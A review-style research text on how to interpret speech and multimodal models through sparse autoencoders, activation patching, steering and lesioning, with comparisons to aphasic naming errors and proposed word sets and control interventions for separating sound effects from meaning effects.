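These experiments rule out few explanations for sound-alike words. The random comparison rules out the simplest form of non-specific damage, in which removing any 159 dimensions would break the models, but it doesn't rule out damage from any change of similar size. Sound encoding, competition, expectation and meaning all remain possible explanations, because Billa scored answers to questions and did not examine which words the models misheard.

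### Features for vowels, words and laughter

A sparse autoencoder finds its features without labels, so the researcher has to name them. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues classed two tests of Whisper small and HuBERT features as "semantic analysis", although both were about sound.

In one test, five speakers pronounced letters of the alphabet. The researchers deleted features in order of how well they distinguished the letter "A" from other vowels. After they deleted 1,152 of 6,144 features (about 19%), a classifier could barely recognise "A", but the other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27% of the features were gone. Sentence context can't explain the result because the speakers said single letters, and the survival of the other vowels counts against general damage. The deletions most likely altered how the model encodes sound, though competition among letter names could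 also explain the result. The researchers tested a classifier rather than Whisper's own output.

The other test matched features to phonemes. The researchers labeled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme was present in more than half of the time steps where the feature was active. They counted a time step as correct if at least one active feature had the right label, and 92% of time steps were correct for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This criterion is generous because about 50 features are active at once. If all 50 had labels and each had an independent 5% chance of matching, at least one would match 92% of the time. The researchers applied a threshold for activity, so fewer than 50 features may have had a chance to match.

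The paper's conclusion calls phonemes "semantic content". Elsewhere, the paper distinguishes its use of "semantic" from the usual one in language research, which concerns what words mean. Readers who miss this distinction could cite the study as evidence that Whisper's encoder has features for meaning, which the study did not test.

*AudioSAE* also shows that steering along the same direction can have a selective effect at one strength and cause general damage at another. Steering 100 features cut Whisper's false detections of speech from 37% to 11% of non-speech recordings, while its word error rate on ordinary speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. At three times the strength, false detections almost disappeared, but the word error rate reached 98.4%.

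In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) studied CosyVoice3, which reads text and generates speech tokens, 25 for each second of audio. For each sparse autoencoder feature, they found the 20 positions where it was most active. They called it an audio feature if at least 80% of these positions were speech tokens, a text feature if at most 20% were, and a mixed feature otherwise.

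Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro described each feature in a sentence. The same model then rated how well new examples fitted the description. The score below is the probability that a genuine example got a higher rating than an unrelated one, so guessing would give 0.5:

| Type of feature | Score at layer 20 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.921 | The word "British"; the letters "ang" in "angry" and "hanging" |
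| Audio | 0.653 | The consonant /k/; laughter |
| Mixed | 0.558 | The word "middle"; the sound "ohl" in speech and writing |

Descriptions of mixed features were barely better than guessing on average, and using one model for both steps may have inflated all three scores. The individual examples are still useful. A feature that is active for "middle" in both speech and writing could equally represent the word's meaning or its form. It should also be active for "centre" to count as evidence of meaning. A text feature may not represent meaning either, because words such as "angry" and "hanging" share letters but are unrelated in meaning.

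Koriagin and colleagues steered three features while the model generated speech. Steering one raised the estimated probability of laughter from 0.02 to 0.79. Another changed how long the speaking part of a recording lasted, from 4.0 seconds normally to 10.6 seconds when they lowered the feature and 2.8 seconds when they raised it. Because lowering and raising it had opposite effects, non-specific damage is a less likely explanation. They report that the spoken content stayed the same, so meaning and expectation are also unlikely explanations for the change in speed. But none of the three features was supposed to change one word into another, so the experiment doesn't help us choose among explanations for "lice" and "rice".

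### When the answer is not in the recording

In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) gave SpiritLM, an interleaved speech-text model, recordings of incomplete facts such as "the capital of Italy is". The model had to write "Rome", which was not in the recording, so the task required factual recall as well as speech recognition.

The researchers used causal mediation, a form of activation patching. After a normal run, they ran the model again with noise added to the subject ("Italy"), which made the correct answer less likely. They then kept the noise but restored one activation at a time from the normal run. The effect of that activation is the amount of probability it recovers:

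$$\text{effect} = P(\text{Rome} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - P(\text{Rome} \mid \text{noise})$$

If the noise lowered the probability of "Rome" to 0.05 and restoring one activation raised it to 0.35, the effect would be 0.30. Averaged over 754 prompts, the effects for written questions were strong at the subject in the early layers and at the last token in the upper layers. The text model that SpiritLM was built from showed nearly the same pattern. The effects for spoken questions were much weaker and more spread out, though some remained around the subject.

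Modica and colleagues couldn't tell whether the difference came from noise in the experiment or from a poor connection between speech and text in the model. The synthetic recordings were imperfect, and Whisper small transcribed them with a 19% word error rate, partly because of proper names. Mishearing can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers kept only prompts that the model completed correctly or nearly correctly. A spoken name also takes up many tokens, so restoring one token may recover less than restoring a written name.

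Non-specific damage can't explain why restoring an activation brings back a particular answer, such as "Rome" for the capital of Italy. "Rome" doesn't sound like "Italy", so acoustic confusion and competition between similar word forms can't explain the link between them. Contextual predictability could, since "Rome" often follows "the capital of Italy is" in text. The restored activation could also have carried only the sound or the name of the subject, which later layers then used to retrieve the answer.

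An intervention can change a model's answer by changing which word it recognises. "Iran" and "Iraq" differ only in their last consonant, but their capitals are Tehran and Baghdad. If an intervention on a spoken question about Iran changes the answer to "Baghdad", the researcher should apply the same intervention while the model transcribes the recording. If the model writes "Iraq", the intervention changed how it recognised the name. If it still writes "Iran", the intervention probably affected what the model did with the name after recognising it.

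## What do naming errors after damage reveal about its location?

Aphasia is a loss of language abilities after brain damage, usually from a stroke. Researchers have long tried to use the wrong words a person says to work out which part of their language system has failed. Researchers who study speech models make the same kind of inference when an intervention turns "lice" into "rice".

The most common test is picture naming. Picture-word interference experiments measure how long people take to answer, but here the evidence is the wrong word itself. The Philadelphia Naming Test has 175 pictures, and scorers sort the responses into classes. For a picture of a cat, the classes are:

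| Response | Class | Real word | Similar meaning | Similar sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | Meaning-related | Yes | Yes | No |
| "cap" | Form-related | Yes | No | Yes |
| "rat" | Mixed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "pen" | Unrelated | Yes | No | No |
| "dat" | Nonword | No | – | Varies |
| "I don't know" | No response | – | – | – |

The meaning-related class is broad. *Using word-picture verification to inform language impairment locus in chronic post-stroke aphasia* includes "pet", "tabby" and "whiskers" as meaning-related errors for "cat". Whiskers are part of a cat, not a similar animal, so even a clearly meaning-related error doesn't show which kind of relation caused it.

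### Dell's model of naming

*Lexical Access in Aphasic and Nonaphasic Speakers* (Dell and colleagues, 1997) applied a two-step model to the naming errors of people with and without aphasia. As *Unification of behavioural, computational and neural accounts of word production errors* describes it, the model has three layers of connected units, which represent semantic features, words and speech sounds. In the first step, the features of a cat activate the word "cat" and, more weakly, words that share some of those features, such as "dog". Activation also flows back from sounds to words, so the sounds of "cat" strengthen "cap" and "rat" before the model selects a word. In the second step, the selected word activates its sounds.

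The 1997 version represented aphasia as a change to the whole network, either in the strength of all connections or in how fast activation fades. *Models of impaired lexical access in speech production* (Foygel and Dell, 2000) compared it with a version that has separate strengths for the connections between meaning and words (*s*) and those between words and sounds (*p*).

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how the two differ. Suppose a picture activates ten features of a cat, and "dog" and "rat" share three of them. Each sound of "cat" then sends 0.9 back to every word that contains it:

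| Word | From meaning | From sounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 10 | 2.7 | 12.7 |
| "rat" | 3 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| "dog" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "cap" | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| "pen" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let the probability of selecting a word *w* depend on its total activation $a_w$:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{a_w}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

"Cat" then wins more than 99.9% of the time. If damage reduces *s* to 30% of its normal value, every total falls to 30%, because the feedback also began with activation from meaning. The totals are then closer together, so the wrong word wins more often.

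If damage instead reduces *p* to a third, the feedback falls to a ninth, because it crosses those connections twice. The model still selects "cat" almost every time, but its sounds receive less activation. Suppose each sound now comes out right 94% of the time, and a quarter of the faulty results happen to be real words that resemble "cat" only in sound. The responses are then:

| | Correct | Meaning-related | Mixed | Form-related | Unrelated | Nonword |
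|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak *s* | 82.8% | 4.5% | 7.7% | 3.1% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Weak *p* | 82.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.7% |

Both kinds of damage produce form-related errors such as "cap" at similar rates, so researchers need the patient's other errors to tell which connections are weak. They fit the model to a patient by finding the values of *s* and *p* that best reproduce the patient's proportions of correct answers and of each type of error. If an imaginary patient names 82% of pictures correctly, with 1% meaning-related errors, 5% form-related errors and 12% nonwords, a weak *p* clearly fits better than a weak *s*.

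Fitting the model also requires deciding how to count pictures that the patient doesn't name, since the model always produces something. *Maintenance Versus Transmission Deficits* distributes these missing responses among the patient's error classes in proportion to their size. A patient with 10 nonwords, 5 form-related errors, 5 meaning-related errors and 20 missing responses would count as having 20 nonwords, 10 form-related errors and 10 meaning-related errors. But failing to answer may be a separate problem. *Models of errors of omission in aphasic naming* (Dell, 2004) reports that, for 14 patients with many missing responses, the best models treated those responses as largely independent of the other errors.

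Researchers also dispute how much a good fit would prove. Ruml and Caramazza (2000), in *An evaluation of a computational model of lexical access*, argued that the 1997 model fitted the data poorly, and that the conclusions drawn from it would not follow even if it were accurate. Dell, Schwartz and colleagues (2000), in *The Role of Computational Models in Neuropsychological Investigations of Language*, replied that this critique was "completely at odds" with how psychologists use models.

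### How many resemblances are coincidences?

A wrong word can sound like the target by chance, especially if the scoring rule is generous. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe the rule for the Philadelphia test in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*. A response counts as similar in sound if it shares the target's first sound, last sound or stressed vowel, any two sounds, or one sound in the same position. By this rule, both "boot" and "key" count as similar in sound to "cat".

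To estimate how often this happens by chance, a researcher can pair each wrong word with a different target from the test, repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the pairs pass the rule. Call that rate *c*. If a share *g* of the actual errors depends on the target's form, and the rest pass only by chance, the observed rate *R* is:

$$R = g + (1-g)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{R-c}{1-c}$$

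The 278 patients in the study by Yang and colleagues averaged 20.3 form-related and 10.7 unrelated words, so *R* is 65%. If we assume a chance rate of 35%, *g* would be 47%, and about six of the 20 form-related errors would be coincidences.

A slip in pronunciation can also produce a real word by chance. Changing one sound of "cat" often gives a word, such as "mat" or "cap", but changing one sound of "stethoscope" almost never does. To estimate the chance rate, a researcher can apply the sound changes in a patient's nonwords to other target words and count how many of the results are real words. If the patient produces real words more often than this, vocabulary is influencing the errors.

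### Do mixed errors show that sound and meaning interact?

In the calculation with weak *s*, "rat" is a more common error than "dog" (7.7% against 4.5%), although both share three features with "cat", because feedback from the sounds /a/ and /t/ gives "rat" extra support. If real speakers also make more mixed errors than expected from chance resemblance, both meaning and sound must have influenced their errors.

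The rival account, the serial model of Willem Levelt and colleagues, has no feedback. As Mascelloni and colleagues describe it, only the selected word activates its sounds, so sound can't influence the selection. Supporters of this model attribute the extra mixed errors to self-monitoring. Speakers check what they are about to say, and when they mean "cat", they are less likely to notice "rat" as a mistake than "dog". If a speaker prepares both wrong words equally often but catches 80% of the "dog" errors and only 60% of the "rat" errors, the speaker will say "rat" twice as often as "dog".

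A third possibility is that activation flows from words to sounds but not back. When a speaker tries to say "cat", the shared meaning partly activates "rat", which in turn activates /r/ and makes a slip from /k/ to /r/ more likely. A version of Foygel and Dell's model without feedback fitted the errors of Italian patients as well as the original did. An excess of mixed errors is therefore evidence that sound and meaning both contributed, but it doesn't show at which stage they combined.

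### Damaging a model that names pictures

Yang and colleagues tested whether a damaged language model makes the same errors as patients. They used LLaVA 1.6, which connects an image encoder to a language model with 13 billion parameters, and asked it to name the test pictures in one word. They left the image encoder intact and added random noise to the weights of one of the language model's 40 layers at a time. They tested 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units affected and amount of noise, each with 50 random seeds. They sorted the answers using a classifier that agreed with speech-language pathologists on 89% of responses.

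| Response | 278 patients, average | LLaVA, all settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47.3% | 39.9% |
| Meaning-related | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| Form-related | 11.6% | 2.1% |
| Mixed | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Unrelated | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Nonword | 8.0% | 21.1% |
| No response | 21.9% | 27.2% |

Form-related errors made up 51% of the patients' real-word errors but only 18% of LLaVA's. Averaged over layers, form-related errors peaked at about 3.5% of LLaVA's responses, and in the most susceptible layer they peaked at 8.4%. Patients whose errors were mainly form-related made such errors on 38% of pictures. The figures for LLaVA include some pictures that it couldn't name even before the damage.

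Even 2.1% may be too high. When the researchers checked these responses with a dictionary and a stricter procedure, only 63% were real words that sounded like the target. One of their examples is "pair" for "pear", which a scorer would have marked as correct if LLaVA had spoken it. They also found that some responses classed as nonwords were real words, and these made up 2% of all responses. If all of those resembled the target, the form-related total would still be 3.3%.

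LLaVA's form-related errors could all be coincidences. Among its real-word errors with no similarity in meaning, 25% counted as form-related, below the chance rate of 35% assumed above. The true chance rate is uncertain, but it could plausibly be high because the rule for counting errors as form-related is generous. Under the heaviest noise, 39% of LLaVA's nonwords still counted as similar in sound to the target, though some may have kept traces of it.

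Mixed errors, which resemble the target in both meaning and sound, should be interpreted with the same caution. Among the patients' errors that were similar in meaning, 18% also sounded similar. For LLaVA the share was 29%, or about 20% after the stricter check, and nearly all of the confirmed cases shared just one sound with the target, at the beginning or end. A system that shows little sign of choosing words by sound can therefore produce as large a share of mixed errors as patients do. Mixed errors would suggest that sound played a part only if they occurred more often than expected by chance.

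### Are text tokens the reason?

The same group later published a more detailed comparison. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, asked whether LLaVA and patients make each type of error on the same pictures. The patient data came from 88 people and 1,007 test sessions. For each class, the researchers calculated how often each of the 175 pictures produced that response in patients and in LLaVA, then correlated the two lists:

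| Response | Correlation between patients and LLaVA |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 |
| Unrelated | 0.44 |
| No response | 0.42 |
| Mixed | 0.41 |
| Nonword that resembles the target | 0.35 |
| Meaning-related | 0.32 |
| Form-related | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Nonword that does not resemble the target | 0.08 (not significant) |

They had predicted the two weak correlations from LLaVA's design. It writes in text tokens, which are pieces of spelling chosen by frequency, and has no separate stage that assembles speech sounds. Words with similar spellings can sound quite different, as "cough" and "dough" do. A patient can say "mat" for "cat" because the words sound alike, but on this account LLaVA has no list of words organised by sound.

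The earlier study gave a slightly different explanation. Many of LLaVA's nonwords resembled the target, so the study concluded that the model has some information about sound but can't use it to find a similar real word. The form-related errors in the later study may also be too poorly labelled to settle the matter. The same classifier labelled them, and in the earlier check over a third of the responses it put in this class did not belong there. Damage to layer 19 alone gave a correlation of 0.27 for form-related errors, which would be significant as a single test, but it is the highest of 40 layers.

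A more serious problem is that the pattern did not hold when the researchers changed software. They tested four smaller models with a second program, and only one or two of the eight classes correlated with patients. The count was just as low when they ran the original LLaVA in that program. Until they find out why, it is unclear how much of the original pattern comes from LLaVA's design. As a direct test, they propose adding a component trained on speech and checking whether patient-like form-related errors appear.

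### Can the errors identify the damaged part?

Very different damage to LLaVA can produce almost the same errors. In the earlier study, the model closely matched one patient both with light noise in 10% of the units of layer 10 and with stronger noise in 30% of the units of layer 34. Both settings matched the patient's rates in at least six of the seven classes, within the variation expected between two tests of the same person. Choosing from many settings, the researchers found such a match for 97.8% of patients, but for only 55.8% when they used each setting's typical result instead of its best one.

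The choice of units within a layer hardly mattered. Noise in the units most involved in naming gave a match for 58.3% of patients, compared with 59.4% for randomly chosen units. This is a weak test, because many settings changed most of a layer, so the two sets of units must have overlapped heavily. The choice of layer did matter, since damage to the first ten layers mostly stopped LLaVA from answering, while meaning-related errors came mainly from layers 17 to 29. The mix of errors therefore gives some information about where the damage is, but not enough to locate it.

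*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also compared targeted with random damage in two text-only models. The researchers disabled up to 2% of the units, choosing those that had contributed most when they trained the models on transcripts of people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. Disabling the same number of random units lowered the models' scores on a clinical language test much less. After random damage, one model still answered "How are you today?" with "I am fine, thank you." But as in Billa's erasure experiments, matching the number of units doesn't control for the amount of disruption. The chosen units may simply be more important for language in general.

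Roll, Kries and colleagues (*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, 2026) addressed this by also comparing damage that caused similar numbers of symptoms. They set random weights to zero in five small models and scored 112,426 outputs. Damage to attention still produced a different mixture of symptoms from damage to feed-forward blocks, but the mixtures were mostly unlike those of patients. Repetition loops appeared in 43% of the models' outputs and 11% of the human ones, while unclear meaning appeared in 14% and 45%, respectively.

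### What carries over to speech recognisers?

Naming a picture starts from meaning, and the speaker has to find the sounds. Transcription starts from the sounds, so it is closer to repeating a word one has just heard. A damaged recogniser should make many form-related errors because its output still has to fit the recording. A high rate of such errors in Whisper would therefore not point to damage at a particular stage. LLaVA's low rate is also no reason to expect a low rate in Whisper. Both models write in text tokens, but Whisper's encoder supplies information about sound that LLaVA never receives.

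Mixed errors also need a different interpretation in a recogniser, which combines evidence from the audio with evidence from the context. "Rat" can gain from both, much as it does in the calculation for Dell's model. If "cat" becomes "rat" more often than it becomes an equally confusable unrelated word, something related to meaning or predictability has contributed. But the two kinds of evidence could add up at the output without any feedback between them.

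Looking at the whole mixture of errors also works for speech models, at least those that can spell nonwords, such as a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0. If an intervention makes such a model produce nonwords along with real words, as Dell's model does when *p* is weak, altered sound encoding explains the errors better than altered competition among word forms does.

A speech LLM can also answer spoken questions such as "Which pet purrs?", a task much closer to picture naming because the answer, "cat", is not in the recording. If damage changes the answer to "cap" while the model still transcribes the question correctly, acoustic confusability can't explain the error. Comparing such errors at the same accuracy with those of the text model the speech LLM was built from would also test whether training on speech provides the phonology that LLaVA appears to lack.

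## Which word sets and comparison interventions separate the explanations?

Aphasia researchers have to work with the errors their patients make, and an error such as "rat" for "cat" doesn't show whether sound or meaning was responsible. A researcher studying a speech model can choose the competing words in advance. The model also scores every word, including words it would never output, so the researcher can vary sound and meaning separately.

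### Four competitors for one target

The model hears "lice" after a neutral lead-in such as "the next word is", and the researcher records how an intervention changes the scores of four other words:

| | Related in meaning | Unrelated in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Similar in sound | "mice" | "dice" |
| Different in sound | "fleas" | "flaws" |

"Mice" and "dice" differ from "lice" only in the first consonant. All three are plural nouns, and they share the letters "ice". "Fleas" and "flaws" are also plural nouns, and each is three sound changes away from "lice". Comparing two words in a row shows the effect of meaning, and comparing two words in a column shows the effect of sound. If Δ is the change in a word's score, the two effects are:

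$$\text{meaning} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\Delta_{\text{mice}}-\Delta_{\text{dice}})+(\Delta_{\text{fleas}}-\Delta_{\text{flaws}})\big]$$

$$\text{sound} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\Delta_{\text{mice}}-\Delta_{\text{fleas}})+(\Delta_{\text{dice}}-\Delta_{\text{flaws}})\big]$$

Two invented interventions show why the transcript alone isn't enough:

| | "mice" | "dice" | "fleas" | "flaws" | Sound effect | Meaning effect |
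|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First intervention | +3.0 | +2.8 | +0.3 | +0.1 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Second intervention | +3.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Both raise "mice" the most and could produce the same wrong word, but only the second has much to do with meaning. If "mice" gains more than "dice" while "fleas" and "flaws" stay level, the most likely reason is that the model represents "mice" as closer in sound to "lice" than "dice" is.

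One starting point is the set of word pairs that Choi and colleagues used to compare near-homophones with synonyms. For "dog", the near-homophone is "dig" and the synonym is "puppy". The set lacks a word that resembles "dog" in both sound and meaning, such as "hog".

### What the words need to have in common

Words in the same row should differ only in meaning. Several other differences could produce a false effect of meaning:

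| Property to match | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Acoustic confusability | In babble, listeners mishear /l/ as /m/ more often than as /r/, so "mice" would beat "rice" on sound alone |
| Word frequency | The more common competitor wins more often |
| Neighbourhood density | Targets with many neighbours change more often than targets with few |
| Length | A longer word leaves more evidence when one part of it is disturbed |
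| Token count | A word's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so a loss of one point per token costs a two-token word two points |
| Spelling overlap | The model may confuse words that share letters or a first token |
| Contextual probability | After "infested with", "mice" is more likely than "dice" whatever the speaker said |

The model's own confusion matrix is the best source for the first property. Token counts depend on the model's vocabulary, so a set matched for Whisper may not be matched for Qwen2-Audio. A text-only language model can estimate contextual probability.

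No set of real words will match on every property. A statistical model can adjust for small remaining differences, but not if, for example, nearly all the related competitors are common words and nearly all the unrelated ones are rare.

### Why natural word lists are biased

Words that sound alike are slightly more likely to be related in meaning, which is a problem for the easier method of collecting every sound-alike pair in a dictionary and sorting the pairs by meaning afterwards. In *Wordform Similarity Increases With Semantic Similarity*, Dautriche, Mahowald and colleagues (2016) compared the 5,000 most frequent words in each of 100 languages on Wikipedia. They measured similarity in form by the edit distance between spellings, and similarity in meaning by whether words occur in the same articles. To estimate the correlation expected by chance, they shuffled the meanings among words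 of equal length 10,000 times. For four-letter words, the real correlation was positive in all 100 languages and significantly above chance in 94.

The correlation between form and meaning is only about 0.04, so form accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in meaning. Most sound-alike words are therefore unrelated in meaning, and a researcher can find words for all four cells. However, the bias is much larger among minimal pairs, which differ in a single letter. They were a median of 3.5 times as common among the tenth of word pairs most related in meaning as among the least related tenth.

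If the number of minimal pairs fell evenly from the most to the least related tenth of word pairs, the most related tenth would contain about 16% of minimal pairs instead of 10%. An intervention that affected only sounds would then produce closely related words 1.6 times as often as random pairing predicts. To find an effect of meaning, a researcher should therefore compare the errors with the other words that sound like the target, not with random words.

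Grammar contributes to the correlation because the lists included inflected forms, and pairs such as "come" and "came" count as related. Dautriche and colleagues excluded most such forms in Dutch, English, French and German, and compared speech sounds instead of letters. The correlation remained at about 0.04, or 0.02 for one-syllable words.

Words can also be similar in both sound and meaning because they share a root. "Skirt" and "shirt" come from the Old Norse and Old English forms of the same word. They fit the mixed cell because they sound alike and both name clothes, but they also share most of their spelling and many of their contexts. Groups such as "glitter", "glimmer" and "glisten" cause a similar problem. Pairs that resemble each other by accident are safer. For example, "lice" and "mice" have different roots, although they form their plurals in the same way, unlike "dice".

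Measuring similarity in meaning by whether words occur in the same articles partly captures contextual predictability, because such words tend to predict one another. Dautriche and colleagues got the same result for English with WordNet. A word set for speech models should be chosen using WordNet or human ratings of meaning, with predictability measured separately.

### Comparison interventions

Even a well-matched word set can't show what the intervention did unless other interventions behave differently on the same words. Each comparison addresses a different alternative:

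| Comparison | What a different result would exclude |
|---|---|
| Random directions of equal size | Damage that any change of that size would cause |
| Activations from another recording of "lice" | An effect of swapping voices, timing or background noise |
| Noise in the audio that causes the same word error rate | An ordinary loss of sound information |
| A known phonetic direction | A simple change to that feature of the consonant |
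| A donor similar only in sound ("dice") | An effect that needs only similar sounds |
| A donor similar only in meaning ("fleas") | An effect that needs only a related meaning |

Random directions can be too weak a comparison. A model's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and later layers may barely respond to a random direction. A stricter comparison is the difference between the activations for two unrelated words, such as "table" and "moon", scaled to the same length as the intervention being tested.

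It is also better to use many random comparisons than three or four. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) compared each result with 200 random alternatives from the same run. They were studying a different question, whether patching two components at once reveals interactions that patching one at a time misses. They looked for interactions at least ten times as visible when they patched both. That threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because in a typical run the top 5% of random alternatives began at a ratio between 7 and 11. A researcher who steers a speech model could similarly test whether the effect is larger than 95% of those from random comparisons.

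The researcher can add noise to the audio at a level that gives the same word error rate as the intervention on a separate set of sentences. Both white noise and babble are worth testing on words that follow a neutral lead-in, so that context can't make up for the lost sound.

Adding a phonetic direction shows how a change in sound alone affects the scores for the chosen words. For "lice" and "mice", the researcher can estimate this direction from nonsense syllables such as "la" and "ma", which have no meaning. If adding it changes all four scores in the same way as the intervention under study, sound alone can explain the intervention's effect.

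A researcher who wants a direction for meaning can first subtract the average activation for each speech sound, as Huo and Dunbar did before they tested for word identity. This reduces the risk of mistaking a voicing direction for an animal direction. But the subtraction doesn't remove all information about sound. A probe could still identify the speech sound more than twice as often as someone who always guessed the most common one.

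Donor words need a baseline of their own. Patching from "fleas" into "lice" brings along the sounds of "fleas" as well as its meaning, while "flaws" has many of the same sounds but an unrelated meaning. With *s* for a word's score, the researcher can calculate:

$$D = \big(s_{\text{mice}}-s_{\text{dice}}\big)_{\text{donor "fleas"}} - \big(s_{\text{mice}}-s_{\text{dice}}\big)_{\text{donor "flaws"}}$$

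If "mice" leads "dice" by 1.5 points with "fleas" as the donor and by 1.2 points with "flaws", only 0.3 points could be due to meaning. As in the patching version of priming, the patch should blend in only a small share of the donor. If "fleas" lasts longer than "lice", their time steps won't line up. To handle this, the researcher can use synthetic speech to give the words equal durations or average the donor's activations over the whole word.

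### Change the task and keep the intervention

If an intervention acts on meaning, for example by making the model treat "lice" more like other small pests, it should have a similar effect when a different-sounding word expresses the same idea or when the model performs a different task.

Whisper can translate other languages into English, which allows a direct test. The French words for "lice" and "mice", "poux" and "souris", sound nothing alike. If the intervention raises the score of "mice" when Whisper translates a recording of "poux", a change to the English consonant /l/ can't be the reason. German would be a poor choice because "Läuse" (lice) and "Mäuse" (mice) rhyme, as the English words do.

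Shared roots can also confound comparisons across languages. When Choi and colleagues paired English words with words from other languages, words with the same meaning were more similar than random pairs, even in an encoder trained only on English. Similar-sounding pairs such as "music" and "musica" probably explain this better than the limited ability to translate that Choi and colleagues suggest, since an encoder trained only on English had no chance to learn Italian vocabulary. Removing names and loanwords and choosing distant languages, as Shim and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem.

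Other changes of task or input exclude different things:

- **Question answering.** A speech LLM can answer whether a spoken word names an animal. As with "Iran" and "Iraq", the researcher also needs the transcript, in case the model misheard "lice" as "dice".
- **Text input.** Typing the word works only for interventions in the language model. Typed "lice" still shares letters with "mice", so "fleas" is a better test word.
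- **Another voice.** An effect that disappears with a new speaker probably depended on details of one recording. One that remains could still be about either sound or meaning.
- **Nonwords.** If "la" also becomes "ma", the consonant is the likelier explanation.

A negative result is harder to interpret because the model may process translation through different directions from transcription, so an intervention on meaning could work in one task and fail in the other. The researcher should include an intervention that is expected to work in the new task, such as replacing the whole activation for a recording of "poux" with the one for "souris". If that has no effect, the location is unsuitable for the test.

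### Homophones

Homophones such as "wait" and "weight" seem to differ in meaning but not in sound. If so, an intervention that switches the output from one spelling to the other could not have worked by changing the sounds.

Natural recordings don't meet this condition. *Letters hide the truth from our eyes* examined 35 pairs of English homophones in American television news, with 200 recordings of each word. A linear classifier used spectrograms to distinguish the words in every pair with better than 50% accuracy. The vowel started later in "wait" than in "weight", for example, while "sell" and "cell" had nearly the same timing but differed in acoustic energy. After the researchers removed differences in duration, the classifier still averaged 62.5% accuracy.

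The acoustic differences between homophones were also related to meaning. The researchers used GPT-2, a text model, to represent each word's meaning in context, and could partly predict the word's spectrogram from that representation. A speech model could therefore learn to distinguish homophones by small acoustic cues, and an intervention could switch "weight" to "wait" by altering those cues.

The solution is to cut out one recording of "wait" and insert it into both sentences, then repeat the test with one recording of "weight". Any remaining difference between the sentences must come from the surrounding words. The cuts may sound unnatural, so both sentences need them.

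Using homophones rules out sound as an explanation, but not contextual expectation. "Wait" is usually a verb and "weight" a noun, so a model can predict the spelling from grammar alone. Noun pairs such as "son" and "sun" are better if they are placed in a sentence where a text-only model assigns them equal probability.

A translation task can provide a stronger test. The French word "avocat" means either "lawyer" or "avocado", so a recording of "c'est un avocat" could mean either. If an intervention on the recording changes Whisper's translation from "lawyer" to "avocado", neither the French sound nor a resemblance between the English words can explain the change. The intervention may still make Whisper favor "avocado" in general, but this would be less likely if the same intervention had little effect on translations of unrelated sentences where either English word would fit.

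### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

A patch can produce the predicted word without changing anything that the model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units have the values *x*, 0 and *x*. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals *x*. The first unit is not connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero.

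If the original input is 1 and the donor input is 5, patching either of the first two units alone has no effect, because the first is disconnected from the output and the second is zero in both runs. But patching along the diagonal direction between them changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the donor's output without changing the third unit, which normally carries the information.

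Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on sentences in which the model had to choose between two names. Replacing the activation of a whole feed-forward block strengthened the model's preference for the correct name by 8%. Replacing it only along a single direction, which they had trained to change the answer, reduced the preference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that was disconnected from the block's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Whisper has feed-forward blocks too, so a researcher who finds a "meaning direction" in one of them can run the same check.

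A learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation without being an illusion. In another part of GPT-2, a learned direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation, and it still reduced it by 127.5% without its disconnected part. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) attributes such excesses to opposing effects from the rest of the activation. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole patch moves the score by 2 points and one direction moves it by 6, the rest must move it back by 4.

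Training that rewards a larger effect selects directions of this kind. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. A direction that pushes "lice" strongly towards "mice" is therefore not better evidence than one that pushes it weakly. Researchers should report a direction's effect next to the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place.

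Checking whether a patched activation looks normal doesn't reliably reveal the problem. In the text models where Liu and Chen built artificial pathways, patches that succeeded through those pathways on the pronoun task were, if anything, closer to normal activations than genuine successes were. Checking later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted every later unit to its range in normal runs with the same output, then measured how much of the model's decision disappeared.

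This test ranked a false success above a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time when individual units were outside their normal range. When every unit was in range and only the combination was abnormal, it did so 39% to 70% of the time in the three larger models (guessing would give 50%). For Whisper, a researcher could record each unit's range on ordinary recordings of "mice" and keep the units within those ranges while patching "lice". If "mice" then loses its lead, the patch probably relied on activity that doesn't normally accompany that word.

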